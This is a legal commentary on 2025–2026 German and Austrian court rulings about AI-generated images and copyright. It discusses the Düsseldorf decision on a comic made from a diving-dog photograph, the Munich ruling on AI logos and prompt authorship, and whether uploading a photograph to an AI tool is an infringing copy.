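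### Who has to name the elements

The recognisable elements test also affects how a claimant prepares her case. She now has to identify which elements of her picture are creative and where they reappear in the other one. When judges decided by overall impression, she could put the two pictures side by side and rely on the resemblance.

The Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) placed the burden of proof on the claimant in case 4 Ob 166/25b, decided on 20 February 2026. According to one of the official headnotes (OGH, 2026), she must assert and prove that someone has interfered with her copyright, which includes showing that the other side took protected design elements. This also applies in interim proceedings, although there Austrian law, like German law, requires her only to make the facts credible.

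Photographs of the two objects can usually serve as evidence, but in a second headnote the OGH required the claimant also to state which specific protected element amounts to the infringement and where it is shown. Judges do not have to search through many photographs for those that support her claim and identify the copied elements themselves.

The Austrian judges derived this rule from general principles of proof, and the headnotes do not cite *Mio/konektra*. But the rule suits the EU test well, because a court can hardly check whether creative elements have reappeared if nobody has identified them. The rule does not bind German courts, but claimants in Germany also generally have to prove the infringement. A photographer therefore has to list the choices she made, such as the angle, the framing and the light, and point to each in the other picture, because a general resemblance may come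 entirely from the unprotected motif.

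## Whether the AI picture was itself a protected work

The Regional Court had refused to ban the comic picture because it considered the picture a free adaptation, which must itself be a new work. Whether an AI picture can be a work was a new question for German judges. According to *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author*, a Wolters Kluwer blog commentary, the Munich Local Court (Amtsgericht, or AG) was the first German court to rule on a prompt writer's claim to be the author of the output. It ruled on 13 February 2026, seven weeks before the Düsseldorf appeal court ruled on the dog picture.

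### Three logos in Munich

The claimant in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) had generated three logos for his personal website. One showed a handshake and a ringing bell, another an envelope in front of a building with columns, and the third a laptop with a law book floating in front of its screen. An acquaintance copied all three onto his own site and did not take them down when asked.

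The two men had been arguing about whether copyright covers AI output. The claimant had told his acquaintance about the logos and warned him of a lawsuit if he used them, so the court suspected the case was partly an academic exercise. It ruled anyway, because both men insisted they also needed a decision about the actual pictures. Nobody disputed the copying, and the claimant submitted his prompts as evidence, so the court could concentrate on authorship.

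The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chips away at a stone, checks the result against the idea in his head and corrects it. His opponent replied that a user only orders a picture, as a customer would from a designer, and cannot foresee what the software will produce.

The court asked whether the creative elements in the prompts "dominate" the output, so that the object as a whole counts as the user's own original creation. A user who leaves the design decisions to the software does not meet this standard, however many instructions he writes. The claimant had pointed out that he used a paid premium version of the tool, but the court considered this irrelevant, along with the time and care he had spent, because copyright does not reward investment or diligence.

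None of the logos passed:

- *The laptop* came from a two-line request for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people can read statutes. The court found no creative decision in it.
- *The envelope* came from a prompt of about 1,700 characters, which the claimant had written and tested. Most of it described qualities, such as modern, minimal and "distinctly original". Where it mentioned shapes, it offered the software a choice of waves, motion lines, rays, concentric circles and others. It fixed one colour exactly, a navy blue with the code #003366, but let the software add more. The court compared the prompt to a written commission for a human designer.
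- *The handshake* took several rounds. The claimant asked for a handshake and a bell mixed into something unique, picked one of four proposals and then requested changes. Some corrected mistakes, such as a finger with the wrong skin colour. Others were vague, such as a more artistic bell or a more feminine hand. The most specific request gave the hand in a suit sleeve darker skin and the other hand lighter skin, to represent diversity. The court held that he had at most slightly influenced individual features of a design that the software had already shaped.

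### Is this stricter than EU law?

Jenkins (2026), in *Skating between human magic and machine*, objects that the Munich court seems to have applied a stricter standard to AI output than to other works, although EU law has only one standard of originality. Other authors can usually show a court the finished object and let it infer the creative choices. The Munich court instead examined the prompts and did not discuss whether the logos would have been works if someone had drawn them without AI. The December 2025 furniture judgment, *Mio/konektra*, strengthens this objection because it does not let courts base their decision mainly on how a designer worked.

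The best reply is that the Munich court needed the prompts to find out who had made the choices. With a drawing this is rarely in doubt, because the person holding the pencil decided where each line went. But an AI picture can look full of choices that no person made, and the file does not show which features the user specified and which the software supplied. A court therefore needs some evidence of how the picture was made.

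The Wolters Kluwer commentary defends the judgment on similar grounds, arguing that a user has not determined the picture if the prompt is so vague that the software could interpret it in a billion ways. It bases this on *Levola Hengelo*, a case about the taste of a cheese, in which the EU judges required a work to be identifiable with sufficient objectivity. That case is a weak basis for the argument because even a finished cheese's taste cannot be identified precisely, whereas a logo file can.

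Wolters Kluwer's comparison with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral is more helpful. Richter had a computer program arrange 11,263 squares of glass, partly at random. But he chose the 72 colours to match the cathedral's medieval windows, prescribed how the patterns should mirror each other, and changed squares where the arrangement happened to resemble something like a number or a face. Wolters Kluwer also cites a 2025 judgment in which the Cologne appeal court treated the window as a work. The judgment adds little, because nobody in the case disputed that the window was a work.

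These arguments justify looking at the prompts, but not the word "dominate". Under the EU judgment in *Infopaq*, copyright can cover even an eleven-word extract if it expresses the author's own creation. By that measure, a user who determined one creative detail of an AI picture would own that detail even if nobody owned the rest, whereas under the Munich formula he might own nothing.

The difference probably did not affect the three logos. Only the instruction about the two hands came close to a creative detail, and joining a dark hand and a light one to represent diversity is an idea that anyone may use. But the difference could matter to someone who carefully designs one figure in a picture and leaves the background to the software.

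### Why the free-adaptation argument failed

heise online and D Young & Co both report that the Düsseldorf Regional Court considered the comic picture a free adaptation, but neither explains how it dealt with the condition that a free adaptation must itself be a work. With pictures drawn by hand, judges can easily pass over this condition, because most drawings meet it.

The appeal court applied the condition strictly. According to D Young & Co's summary, the court held that an AI picture can be a work only if a person creatively influenced the design of that specific picture, and not if the software ultimately made the creative decisions. The judges did not rule out copyright in AI pictures, but D Young & Co describe such protection as exceptional.

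The dog school operator therefore had to show that his picture was one of the exceptions. According to heise online, anyone who claims in court that an AI picture is their own independent work bears the full burden of presenting and proving the facts. The judges had told him to explain his prompts and creative decisions. He did not, so they did not recognise the picture as a work.

The photographer had to show that he had infringed her copyright, but she did not have to prove that his picture was not a work. Proving that would have been nearly impossible without access to his account with the AI service.

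In Munich, the AI user sued, and he also bore the burden of proof. AG München relied on a 2025 ruling on Birkenstock sandals, in which the Federal Court of Justice had placed the burden on the person claiming copyright. In both Düsseldorf and Munich, the person who needed the AI picture to be a work had to show why it was one, and that person is usually the only one who knows what prompts were used.

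Because these were interim proceedings, the dog school operator only had to make his account credible. A sworn statement and a saved prompt history might have been enough if they showed creative decisions. If his whole instruction had been "make this a comic", disclosing it would not have helped him.

The law firm Taylor Wessing, in its commentary *Once again no copyright protection for AI generated output* (2026), advises AI users to document every substantial creative contribution with descriptions of the process, interim results and editing steps. A record made during the work is more convincing than one reconstructed after a warning letter arrives.

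### What could make an AI picture a work

According to heise online, the Düsseldorf judges mentioned three ways in which a user's personality can find expression in an AI picture:

- extremely detailed settings chosen in advance
- continuous and very specific corrections during prompting
- a conscious, creative selection from many intermediate results

D Young & Co seem to contradict the last point. They write that simply selecting one AI picture from several "suggestions" is not sufficient.

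The Munich judgment shows how the two accounts are compatible. Citing a commentary on the Copyright Act, AG München held that a user can exert creative influence through sufficiently individual settings, possibly combined with selecting among the results, but that choosing one of several "suggestions" is not enough on its own. D Young & Co's account of the Düsseldorf decision follows this passage so closely, including the quotation marks around "suggestions", that the Düsseldorf judges very probably used the same formula. D Young & Co also advise users to document how they selected among the outputs, which would be pointless if selection never counted. Selection can therefore support a claim to authorship, but only if the user also shaped the pictures he chose from.

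The same is true of photographers, although it rarely causes them trouble. A photographer who takes two hundred pictures of a diving dog and keeps one has also chosen the position, lens and light for all of them, whereas an AI user who asks for "a funny diving dog" two hundred times and keeps the best result has only made a selection.

Whether a setting counts as creative depends on what it controls. A user can freely choose 0.75 instead of 0.7 for Stable Diffusion's strength setting, but that choice, like the choice of a table's exact height, doesn't reflect the user's personality. Users have more control if they supply their own sketch of a pose, or mark one area of a picture and have the software redo only that area until it looks the way they want.

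The exaggerated paws in the picture could have helped the dog school operator's case. If he had wanted a clumsy-looking dog, specified the size of the paws, the angle of the body and the thickness of the outlines, and then corrected the drawing until it matched his idea, he would have had a respectable argument that the picture was his work. If the software added the paws on its own, they express nobody's personality. Because the picture looks the same either way, his silence about how it was made badly damaged his case.

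People can also contribute something creative after the software has finished, and AG München accepted that such later intervention can lead to protection. Wolters Kluwer gives the American example of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*. The US Copyright Office did not protect the comic's individual AI images, but it recognised the author's arrangement of them into a sequence with her own text.

Someone who creates a work and then feeds it into an AI tool keeps the copyright in the original. Morgan Lewis describes a dispute over song lyrics in which a German court concluded, partly from sworn statements, that the claimant had written the original text herself. AI had changed the lyrics afterwards, but the court treated the changed versions as adaptations of her text and upheld her claim. An appeal was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt in June 2026. The dog school operator could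 not claim copyright this way, because the photograph he uploaded was someone else's.

### A painter who worked to order

AG München compared a long prompt to a commission for a human designer, assuming that placing such an order does not make the customer an author. Eight weeks earlier, the Munich appeal court had ruled on a real commission in OLG München (2025), which concerned the Paris Bar paintings. The painter had copied photographs of the Berlin restaurant for Martin Kippenberger and wanted recognition as co-author. Kippenberger's estate argued that the painter had only carried out instructions.

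Kippenberger put on an exhibition in the restaurant in 1991 to protest against a large art show that had left him out. According to OLG München, he had the exhibition photographed, chose one of the pictures and gave an enlarged print to a firm of poster painters. He did not know or care which of its employees would paint it. The painter received the print and a primed canvas through a go-between and had no contact with Kippenberger.

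The estate argued that hardly any instruction could be more detailed than a photograph to copy. Kippenberger had also decided the size and, by choosing this firm, the style. The estate warned that artists could no longer employ skilled assistants without fear of having to share their copyright. It also noted that the painter himself had once compared the job to an online order.

The judges distinguished between authors and assistants. An assistant only carries out someone else's design and has no room for creative choices. Whether a person is an author or an assistant depends on the facts of each case, whatever the contract calls him. If someone has made a picture by hand, the court presumes that he is its author. Anyone who objects that the instructions left the maker no freedom has to prove it, because instructions that prescribe every step are a rare exception.

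The judges then compared the paintings with the photographs. The first painting had visible brushstrokes and a warm orange-red tone that the photograph lacked. The painter had put blue into the shadows of the tablecloths and napkins, removed distracting reflections and let light fall across the floor from the left. Similar blues and salt shakers appeared in his earlier paintings. He had used a projector to transfer the image, but the judges held that enlarging it did not explain these changes. They found that he was at least a co-author of this painting and of a second one from 1993, which shows the first one hanging on the restaurant's wall.

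Turning even a photograph into another kind of picture involves many decisions. A human painter who makes them becomes an author, but nobody does if software makes them. The customer does not become the author merely because no human painter is involved. The dog school operator also could not rely on the presumption that applies to handmade pictures.

The dog school operator's position was weaker than Kippenberger's in another way. Kippenberger had organised the exhibition and chosen the photograph that recorded it. The operator started from someone else's photograph, and according to heise online, his picture differed from it completely in perspective, anatomy and dynamics. These differences helped him against the accusation of copying, but they could make the picture a protected work only if he had determined them himself.

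Giving instructions can still make someone an author. The painter had asked only to be named as co-author, so the judges could rule for him without denying Kippenberger a share. They held that co-authors do not need to communicate, as long as they intend to help shape a single work. According to the legal website RA Plutte, the Cologne Regional Court similarly held in November 2025 that a person who creatively determines the motif and scene of a photograph can be its co-author alongside the photographer. An AI user who determined a scene as precisely would have a similar argument, but no human co-author to share the copyright with.

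### A picture without an owner

The appeal court's findings imply that nobody held copyright in the comic picture. The dog school operator had not shown that he was its author. Neither the software nor the company behind it could be the author, because under German law only humans can be authors. The photographer would have had rights in the picture only if it contained protected elements of her photograph.

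Taylor Wessing note that other people can generally use such a picture freely, unless trade mark, design or other rights prevent it. Copyright would not stop a rival dog school or the photographer from copying it from the website. AG München added that output generated entirely by software does not qualify for a related right either. On that view, the dog school operator could not rely on the shorter protection for simple photographs.

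He may still be able to claim copyright in the picture, because the judges decided only that he had not made his authorship credible in interim proceedings. If he later sued a rival and produced a detailed record of his prompts and corrections, a court could reach a different conclusion.

The defendant's liability to the photographer did not depend on whether the AI picture was itself a protected work. If no creative element of her photograph is recognisable in the picture, her copyright in the photographic work does not cover it, and he does not need the free-adaptation rule. If a creative element is recognisable, the rule does not help him, because under *Porsche 911* the picture would not keep sufficient distance from her photograph.

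The Düsseldorf judges did not recognise the AI picture as a work and still allowed its publication. This result is incompatible with the argument that, because only a new work can be a free adaptation, a picture that is not a work remains an ordinary adaptation that nobody may publish without consent. That argument would also give photographers control over AI pictures that contain nothing of theirs that copyright protects.

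Under the government's explanation of the 2021 reform, a new work could keep traces of an older one. A painter who kept a faint trace of a photographer's lighting might once have relied on that explanation. Since December 2025 it has been doubtful whether the painter still could, because under the EU test a trace is enough for infringement if it is both creative and recognisable.

The free-adaptation rule may still matter for the section 72 right, which protects simple photographs regardless of creativity. If a court found that the comic picture used the image recorded in the photograph, the dog school operator might need the rule, and he would then have to show that his picture was a work.

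## Why the court found no copying

With the free-adaptation rule out of consideration, the case depended on whether the comic picture contained any part of the photographer's work that copyright protects. The appeal court identified the creative features of her photograph, separated them from the motif, and did not find them in the dog school operator's picture.

### The photographer's choices

The German journal Medien Internet und Recht published the decision with headnotes, which summarize its main legal points. Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer* quotes the first headnote in English. Under this headnote, protection for a photographic work is "generally limited" to the image's composition, perspective, lighting, and the sharpness or blur the photographer gets by combining aperture and exposure time.

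Composition, which most reports call framing, is what the photographer includes in the picture and where she puts it. Perspective depends on the position of the camera. If the camera is half a metre from a dog's nose, hindquarters a metre further back appear at a third of the nose's scale. From three metres away they appear at three quarters, and zooming in doesn't change that ratio. A photographer can fill the frame with the dog's head from either position, but only the closer one makes the body look much smaller than the head.

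The aperture is the opening in the lens, and a wide one leaves only a thin layer of the scene sharp. The exposure time determines how much a moving subject smears. Both also affect brightness, so a photographer who changes one usually has to change the other. An aperture of f/4 at 1/500 of a second lets in about as much light as the much smaller f/11 at 1/60. The pictures look quite different, though. With a 35 mm lens on a full-frame camera, focused half a metre away, f/4 keeps a layer about 5 centimetres deep in focus, and a dog crossing the frame at one metre per second moves 2 millimetres during the exposure. At f/11 the layer is about 13 centimetres deep, and the dog moves nearly 17 millimetres. (These figures are for air. Water and an underwater housing change them somewhat.)

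Both settings give a correctly exposed picture, so the choice between them is free of technical necessity. That freedom alone does not make the choice creative. The appeal court found the creativity in the visible result. According to Fstoppers, the judges noted that the chosen perspective and blur made the dog's body almost disappear, and they regarded the interplay of sharpness and movement as the artistic accomplishment.

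This description fits the EU judgment of December 2025, which requires creative choices to be visible in the object. It also attributes much of the photograph's creativity to effects that drawings rarely have. An illustrator can imitate shallow focus with soft edges, or movement with speed lines, but a flat comic made with an AI tool will usually have neither effect. In most cases, the photographer therefore has to rely mainly on framing, perspective and light to claim that a drawing copies her photograph.

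The headnote does not mention editing, although *Painer* counts it among a photographer's choices and heise online reports that this photograph was elaborately post-processed. Editing can matter a great deal. In 2012 an English court found that a picture of a red London bus in front of a black-and-white Parliament infringed copyright in an earlier photograph with the same colour treatment, even though the maker of the later picture had assembled it from different photographs. None of the reports explains what edits the dog photographer made. If she mostly adjusted colours and contrast, turning the photograph into a flat cartoon would probably have replaced those adjustments.

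### The dog, the toy and the water

The appeal court treated a dog reaching under water for a red toy as a motif that anyone may use. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the court found that everything the AI picture took from the photograph was in the public domain.

The motif was not new either. The American photographer Seth Casteel published a whole book of such pictures, *Underwater Dogs*, in 2012.

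It is harder to say where a motif ends and protected expression begins. *Copyright Protects Your Choices, Not Your Subject* (Shkurka, 2026), a comment from the British law firm Briffa, cites the English Court of Appeal's judgment in *Martin v Kogan*, a dispute over who had written a film script. The English judges said that taking a sufficiently general idea does not infringe copyright, even if an original work embodies it, but that "it is a question of degree".

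"A dog under water" is a general idea. "A dog under water reaching for a red toy" is more specific but still fits countless pictures. If we add that the camera is right in front of the dog's nose, that the head fills the frame and that the body dissolves into blur behind it, we rule out most of those pictures, and the rest are close to the photographer's. The Düsseldorf judges placed the boundary between general idea and protected expression after the red toy. That seems right, because the description up to that point doesn't include how she photographed the scene.

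### The comparison, feature by feature

The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate* reports that the judges, following the EU Court of Justice, looked for recognisable adoption of specific creative elements. heise online's English version says that the elements must have been adopted "exactly", a much stricter requirement that the EU judgment does not support. A slightly shifted framing or an angle a few degrees off can still be recognisable.

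The table puts together what Fstoppers, heise online and D Young & Co report about the two pictures.

| Feature | Her photograph | His AI picture |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Tight crop with little beyond the head and the toy | The whole dog |
| Perspective | The body almost disappears behind the head | A different perspective, with the body in view |
| Sharpness | Shallow focus and a blurred body | A flat cartoon |
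| Movement | A dynamic effect from exposure and aperture | No such effect |
| Anatomy | A real dog as the lens showed it | Exaggerated paws |
| Light | One of the choices the court considered protectable | Her lighting does not reappear |

The clearest difference is in framing. The AI picture shows the whole dog, while the photograph shows mainly its head. This change also removes most of the effect of the close camera position. The findings on sharpness and movement follow from the drawing style. The row on light has the least detail because the reports list light among the things the AI picture did not copy but do not describe how the photographer lit the dog.

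Anatomy differs from the other features in the comparison because the photographer did not design the dog. The paws were not her creative choice, so enlarging them removes nothing of hers from the picture. A difference in an unprotected feature would have counted under the old overall impression test, but under the new one it should count only as evidence of something else, for instance that the software had redrawn the body and lost the foreshortening produced by her camera position. heise online lists anatomy alongside perspective and dynamics, and if the judges gave the paws any weight of their own, they went back to comparing overall impressions.

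The photographer needed only one creative element of the photograph to reappear in the comic picture. Based on the court's findings about framing, perspective, light and sharpness, none did.

The two pictures can still look very much alike. Digital Camera World's writer, who sides with the photographer, calls the cartoon "incredibly similar" to her photograph. According to Fstoppers, the court accepted that recognising the same dog and setting did not by itself show copying. Under the EU test, a creative element of the photograph must be recognisable. Someone who knows the dog might recognise its ears or coat in anyone's picture of it, but those features are not the photographer's creative work.

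The same writer wonders what would have happened if the uploaded picture had shown Mickey Mouse, and asks why a photographer's real-world image should be treated differently. An artist designed Mickey's round ears, gloves and facial proportions, so these remain creative elements when someone draws him from behind or in another style. A dog photographer's creative choices concern the picture rather than the dog, and a new angle and crop can remove nearly all of them.

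### Staging

The headnote mostly lists choices a photographer makes with the camera. *Painer* also covers choices made before the photo is taken, such as the background and the pose. A photographer of diving dogs may pick the dog, the toy and the pool, and decide where the toy enters the water. If courts treated the headnote as a complete list, those choices would count as part of the motif, which anyone is free to use.

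The reports disagree about whether the photograph was staged. Duhanic (2026) discusses the ruling under the heading of "staged photography" in *Copyright liability for AI-outputs*, an article in the Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice. But Fstoppers writes that the photographer came across the scene rather than creating it, and Shkurka calls it an idea that the photographer captured but didn't create.

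None of the reports attributes either description to the court. Fstoppers credits its sentence to "legal analysts", and the other description is Shkurka's own commentary. The reports attribute a narrower finding to the judges, that the motif was not protectable and the AI picture had taken nothing else. The judges could reach that conclusion whether she had thrown the toy herself or happened to be in the pool when someone else did.

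The photographer probably arranged the scene, since she specialises in these pictures and dogs seldom dive for toys in front of an underwater camera by chance. But arranging a scene is not the same as designing it creatively.

The photographer's side can make a good argument from the Cologne judgment. RA Plutte report that, under this judgment, creatively determining a photograph's motif and scene can make someone its co-author. A contribution that makes someone an author must be something copyright protects, and it would be odd if everyone could freely copy that contribution when one person both sets the scene and presses the shutter. The Landgericht Düsseldorf also awarded damages in 2024 for pictures based on another painter's motifs, and a photographer who builds a set invents an arrangement much as a painter does.

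The court's defenders can reply that the word "generally" in the headnote allows exceptions, and that "composition" can cover how objects are arranged in front of the lens as well as how they are framed. Even then, the photographer would own only her particular arrangement. The parts of her staging that reappear in the AI picture are a dog, a red toy and water. Red stands out well against blue-green water, so it is a sensible but hardly personal choice of colour, and once the toy is in the pool, the dog decides how to reach for it.

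The claimant would also have had to specify which parts of the arrangement were her creation, at least if German courts require as much precision from claimants as the Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) does. No report mentions that she did so.

The court was probably right about the motif on these facts, but its headnote could mislead judges in a case with a more elaborate set. Suppose a photographer puts a woman in a yellow raincoat on a stack of six books in a flooded ballroom, with a stuffed heron looking over her shoulder. Someone uploads the photograph and publishes a comic version from a different angle, with a wider crop and flat light. The comic keeps none of the camera choices, but it keeps the woman, the books and the heron in the same, obviously staged arrangement. Under *Painer* this copy should infringe, but a judge who considered only the list in the headnote would miss the infringement.

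### The photograph as direct input

Digital Camera World's main objection is about the upload. A human illustrator looks at a photograph and interprets it, whereas here the software received the photograph itself and could process all of it. Whether the upload was lawful is a separate legal question, but the objection also bears on whether the finished picture should be easier to treat as a copy because of how it was made.

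This argument has some merit. The photographer's framing, light and blur were all in the file, so the software worked with her protected expression from the first step. The EU test requires that creative elements be used and that they be recognisable in the result, and one can argue that the upload alone satisfies the first part. The dog school operator got a finished illustration from her work with very little of his own, and it seems unfair that she should have less protection against thorough processing by a machine than against a clumsy tracing.

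But the second part of the test must still be met, and *Pelham* supports the dog school operator on that point. A sampler copies directly from the recording, yet he is free to use an extract that he has made unrecognisable. It would be strange to give a photographer more control over unrecognisable parts of her picture than a record producer has over an unrecognisable sample.

The technology supports the same conclusion. An upload's composition can survive almost entirely or hardly at all, depending on the tool and its settings, so the upload alone shows little about how much of the photograph remains in the output. The output is better evidence, and both sides can see it.

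In copyright law, a picture's origin matters only when it resembles an earlier work, because independent creation excuses even a strong resemblance. A picture made from someone's photograph is not a copy if it doesn't resemble the photograph. Otherwise, the photographer would control every picture that anyone made with her file, even one of a lighthouse. The appeal court was therefore right to judge the published picture by what it shows.

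### Four variations

The Düsseldorf judges ruled only on the picture in front of them. The four cases below are invented, and their results come from applying the court's test. They cover only copyright in the photographic work and leave aside exceptions such as parody. In each case, the photograph's creative elements are the tight crop, the close frontal perspective, the light, and the combination of sharp and blurred areas that suggests movement.

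Suppose the dog school operator had used a comic filter that kept the photograph's crop, angle and blur. The fur would become flat colour and the head would get a black outline, but the head would be the same size and in the same place, with the body still blurred behind it. This would very probably infringe, because the photographer's main decisions would still be visible. Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe are a famous example of this type of picture. Digital Camera World mentions them because Warhol had not asked to use Gene Kornman's publicity photograph. Warhol cropped the photograph and added garish colours, but Monroe's pose and Kornman's camera angle are still easy to recognise.

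The photographer would have a weaker case against a filtered picture that kept only the tight crop. Many animal portraits show little more than a head, so a court might not consider the crop creative without the perspective and the blur. The photographer would then have to show that enough of the combination remained.

A business that runs a photograph through an automatic filter may infringe copyright when it saves the result, before anything appears on its website. According to the OLG München, an altered version with no creative expression of its own falls under the author's right to control copying. Unlike an adaptation, which people may make in private, a copy needs consent or a legal exception from the start.

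In the second case, the AI tool shows the same dog from the side. The software has to generate most of the flank because the original photograph barely shows it, and the new picture loses the close frontal perspective and the crop. Any owner could recognise the dog by its markings, but the photographer did not create those, so the new picture would normally be lawful. The answer could change if the photographer had lit the dog in an unusual way, say with a single beam from below that turned the bubbles into a bright column, and the side view reproduced that light, because copying one creative element is enough to infringe.

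The third picture comes from a text prompt alone, typed by a user who has never seen the photograph: "comic of a dog reaching for a red toy under water". The words describe only the motif, so if the result has a different crop and perspective, no question of copying arises. *Blogger's Photo Republication Isn't Fair Use* (Goldman, 2026), an American law professor's comment on a dispute over a photograph of a dog and a cat, makes the same distinction under US law. Goldman writes that the idea behind that photograph was free to use, but staging it took props and two animals willing to cooperate at the same moment, whereas an image like it is "trivially easy" to create with ChatGPT. In practice, many photographers were protected by the effort it took to imitate them, which copyright never covered.

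A resemblance in the protected elements would make the text-prompt case harder. If it is pure coincidence, there is no infringement. But image models can occasionally reproduce pictures from their training data, particularly ones that appear there many times, so a court might have to find out whether her photograph was among them. A user could also have her photograph open in another window and describe her choices in the prompt, asking for "an extreme close-up from the front, body lost in blur, light from the surface above". If the result recognisably has those features, he should not avoid liability just because he didn't upload the photograph, just as a photographer should not avoid it by setting up someone else's scene and taking the picture again.

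The fourth picture is a near-identical photorealistic copy in which the software has made the toy blue and moved a few bubbles. PhotoWorkout expects that a version that keeps the framing, perspective, lighting and focus would still infringe, and the court's reasoning supports this. The picture keeps every element on the court's list, and the toy's colour was probably unprotected anyway. Because the software's changes have no creative expression, the Munich court's rule would again make this a copy rather than an adaptation.

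The fourth picture is unlawful for reasons other than photorealism. If the software had instead produced a photorealistic side view of the whole dog in even light, many people would probably find it closer to the photograph than the comic filter's version, because it would also look like a real photograph of the same animal. The photographer could still stop the comic filter's version, but probably not the realistic picture.

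## What the photographer could still claim

The photographer's application challenged the finished comic picture. Neither Morgan Lewis nor heise online mentions a request about uploading her photograph to an AI tool. A German civil court may not grant more than the claimant asks for, so, going by these reports, the refusal leaves open whether the dog school operator was allowed to upload it.

### The upload as a copy

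An AI tool needs a copy of a photograph to transform it. The user's browser reads the file into working memory and sends it to the provider, whose server stores it and converts it into a form the model can use. Section 16 covers even temporary copies. Universität Leipzig's *KI und Urheberrecht*, an introduction for AI users, warns that uploading a protected picture counts as copying and normally requires the author's permission.

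The best precedent is the LAION case on training data. The photographer in that case objected that his picture was copied during the analysis, according to the 2024 judgment reproduced by Dalloz Actualité (2024). The finished dataset contained only a link and a description. Morgan Lewis reports that the Hamburg appeal court still treated downloading and processing the picture as copying, and that LAION won because exceptions applied. By the same reasoning, an upload can infringe even if nothing protected remains in the output.

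The law professor de la Durantaye (2026) seems to disagree. In *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*, she told a committee of the German parliament that running an AI application often involves no act relevant to copyright, as long as the output neither copies nor adapts protected content. But she was describing AI use in general, which mostly starts from typed text. When she discusses training, she counts even a brief copy in working memory as relevant, and an uploaded photograph is also copied into working memory.

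*Pelham* gives the dog school operator a better argument. If a sampler always infringed by making the first, exact copy, his freedom to use unrecognisable samples would be of little use. The same reasoning applies to unrecognisable photographs. The photographer can answer that the EU judges based this freedom on the freedom of the arts and did not rule on preparatory copies. A business that has software restyle a photograph for its website has a weaker claim to artistic freedom than a music producer.

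The photographer could also argue that the AI provider made the copy, but this would probably fail. In a 2009 case about online video recorders, the Federal Court of Justice treated the customer as the maker of a recording if the provider's system ran automatically at the customer's command.

A server outside Germany would complicate the photographer's claim, because each country's copyright law applies to copies made on its territory. German courts can still rule on copying abroad. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered the operator of an AI music generator to stop copying certain songs in the United States for training. The dog school operator could try to rely on fair use, a flexible exception in US law, for an upload to an American server, but not for any copy made on his own computer in Germany.

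If the photographer won her claim over the upload of her photograph, she could obtain a ban on further uploads, deletion of the stored file and damages, but the comic picture might stay on the website. Courts often set such damages at the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed, which may be low for one photograph used once as a template. She might instead claim a share of what the defendant earned through the upload, but she would have to show that the comic picture on the dog school's website had earned him money.

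Digital Camera World would prefer technical protections, built into images or AI platforms, that stop users from uploading other people's work. Without them, most photographers will never learn of an upload, because the output may show no trace of it and the evidence is in the user's account.

### Temporary copies, data mining and private copying

Even if the upload was a copy, an exception might permit it. Section 44a allows temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. Their sole purpose must be to enable a transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use. The dog school operator can argue that making a non-infringing picture is a lawful use and that the tool needs the upload only for a few seconds.

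How well this defence works depends on the tool. In *Infopaq*, the EU Court of Justice required the process to delete the copy automatically. A chatbot that keeps uploaded pictures in the user's history until he deletes them fails that condition. In a second ruling in the dispute, in 2012, the court added that the temporary copying must not lead to a modification of the work. Image-to-image tools are made to modify pictures. He could reply that a result without any of her creative choices is a new picture rather than a modified version of hers, but no court appears to have accepted this argument for an AI upload.

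Section 44b permits copying for text and data mining. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the statute defines this as the automated analysis of "single or several" digital works to gain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. One photograph is therefore enough, and an image model analyses the upload in some sense.

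The dog school operator's purpose makes it difficult to apply section 44b. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht*, the court's press release on the LAION case, explains that the nonprofit downloaded the photograph to check whether it matched its description. The dog school operator wanted a picture for his website, and any information the software extracted was only a means of making it. If every computation on a file counted as mining, section 44b would cover almost any digital editing, and the other exceptions would rarely be needed. The Federal Court of Justice plans to rule in the LAION case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and may say more about what counts as analysis.

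Section 44b also requires lawful access to the work, and it does not apply if the right holder has reserved the use. A reservation for works available online must be machine-readable. For a file that a photographer hands over privately, a sentence in the contract or the accompanying email should be enough. The broader exception in section 60d, which applies despite a reservation, is for research and would not help a dog school.

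Private copying, under section 53, is the easiest exception to rule out on the known facts. It lets a natural person make single copies for private use if the copies serve no commercial purpose, even indirectly, and the source is not obviously unlawful. It does not cover a picture made for a business website. He would have a better case if he had made the comic for fun at home and only later decided to publish it. Section 53(6) forbids putting private copies online, but he would have put the comic online, not the copy of her photograph.

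Of the three exceptions, section 44a seems the most promising for the defendant, at least if the tool deletes uploads immediately. If the tool stores them, the photographer has a good claim.

### Does section 72 cover a redrawn picture?

The Düsseldorf headnote quoted in the press concerns photographic works. Reports of the decision do not mention the separate right in simple photographs, for which the photographer would not have to show any creative choice. Section 72 applies the rules for photographic works "correspondingly" to simple photographs but does not explain what would count as an adaptation of an uncreative picture.

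Austria has a similar right. According to a headnote of its Supreme Court (OGH), anyone who wants to exploit an adaptation needs the original author's consent, and Austrian law extends this rule to simple photographs. The rule still leaves open whether a new picture is an adaptation of the photograph or merely shows the same dog.

The photographer's best argument is an analogy with sound recordings. Her effort went into every part of the file that the AI tool processed, just as a producer's effort goes into every part of a recording. She could therefore argue that if a recognisable two-second sample can infringe, so can a comic made from her photograph.

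Her opponent can use the same analogy. The producer's right protects the recorded sounds, so a band that makes its own recording of the tune does not infringe that right, however similar the result. A drawing made from a photograph resembles a cover version because it may show the same scene but contains none of the recorded image. On this view, section 72 covers scans, crops, collages and filtered versions of a photograph, but not pictures that someone has drawn afresh.

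AI pictures can fall on either side of that line. At a low strength setting, much of the upload's layout carries over, so the result is closer to a heavily processed sample. At a high setting, or with a tool that uses the photograph only as a reference, the result is closer to a cover version. The comic picture is probably closer to a cover version, since the software had to supply most of the dog's body.

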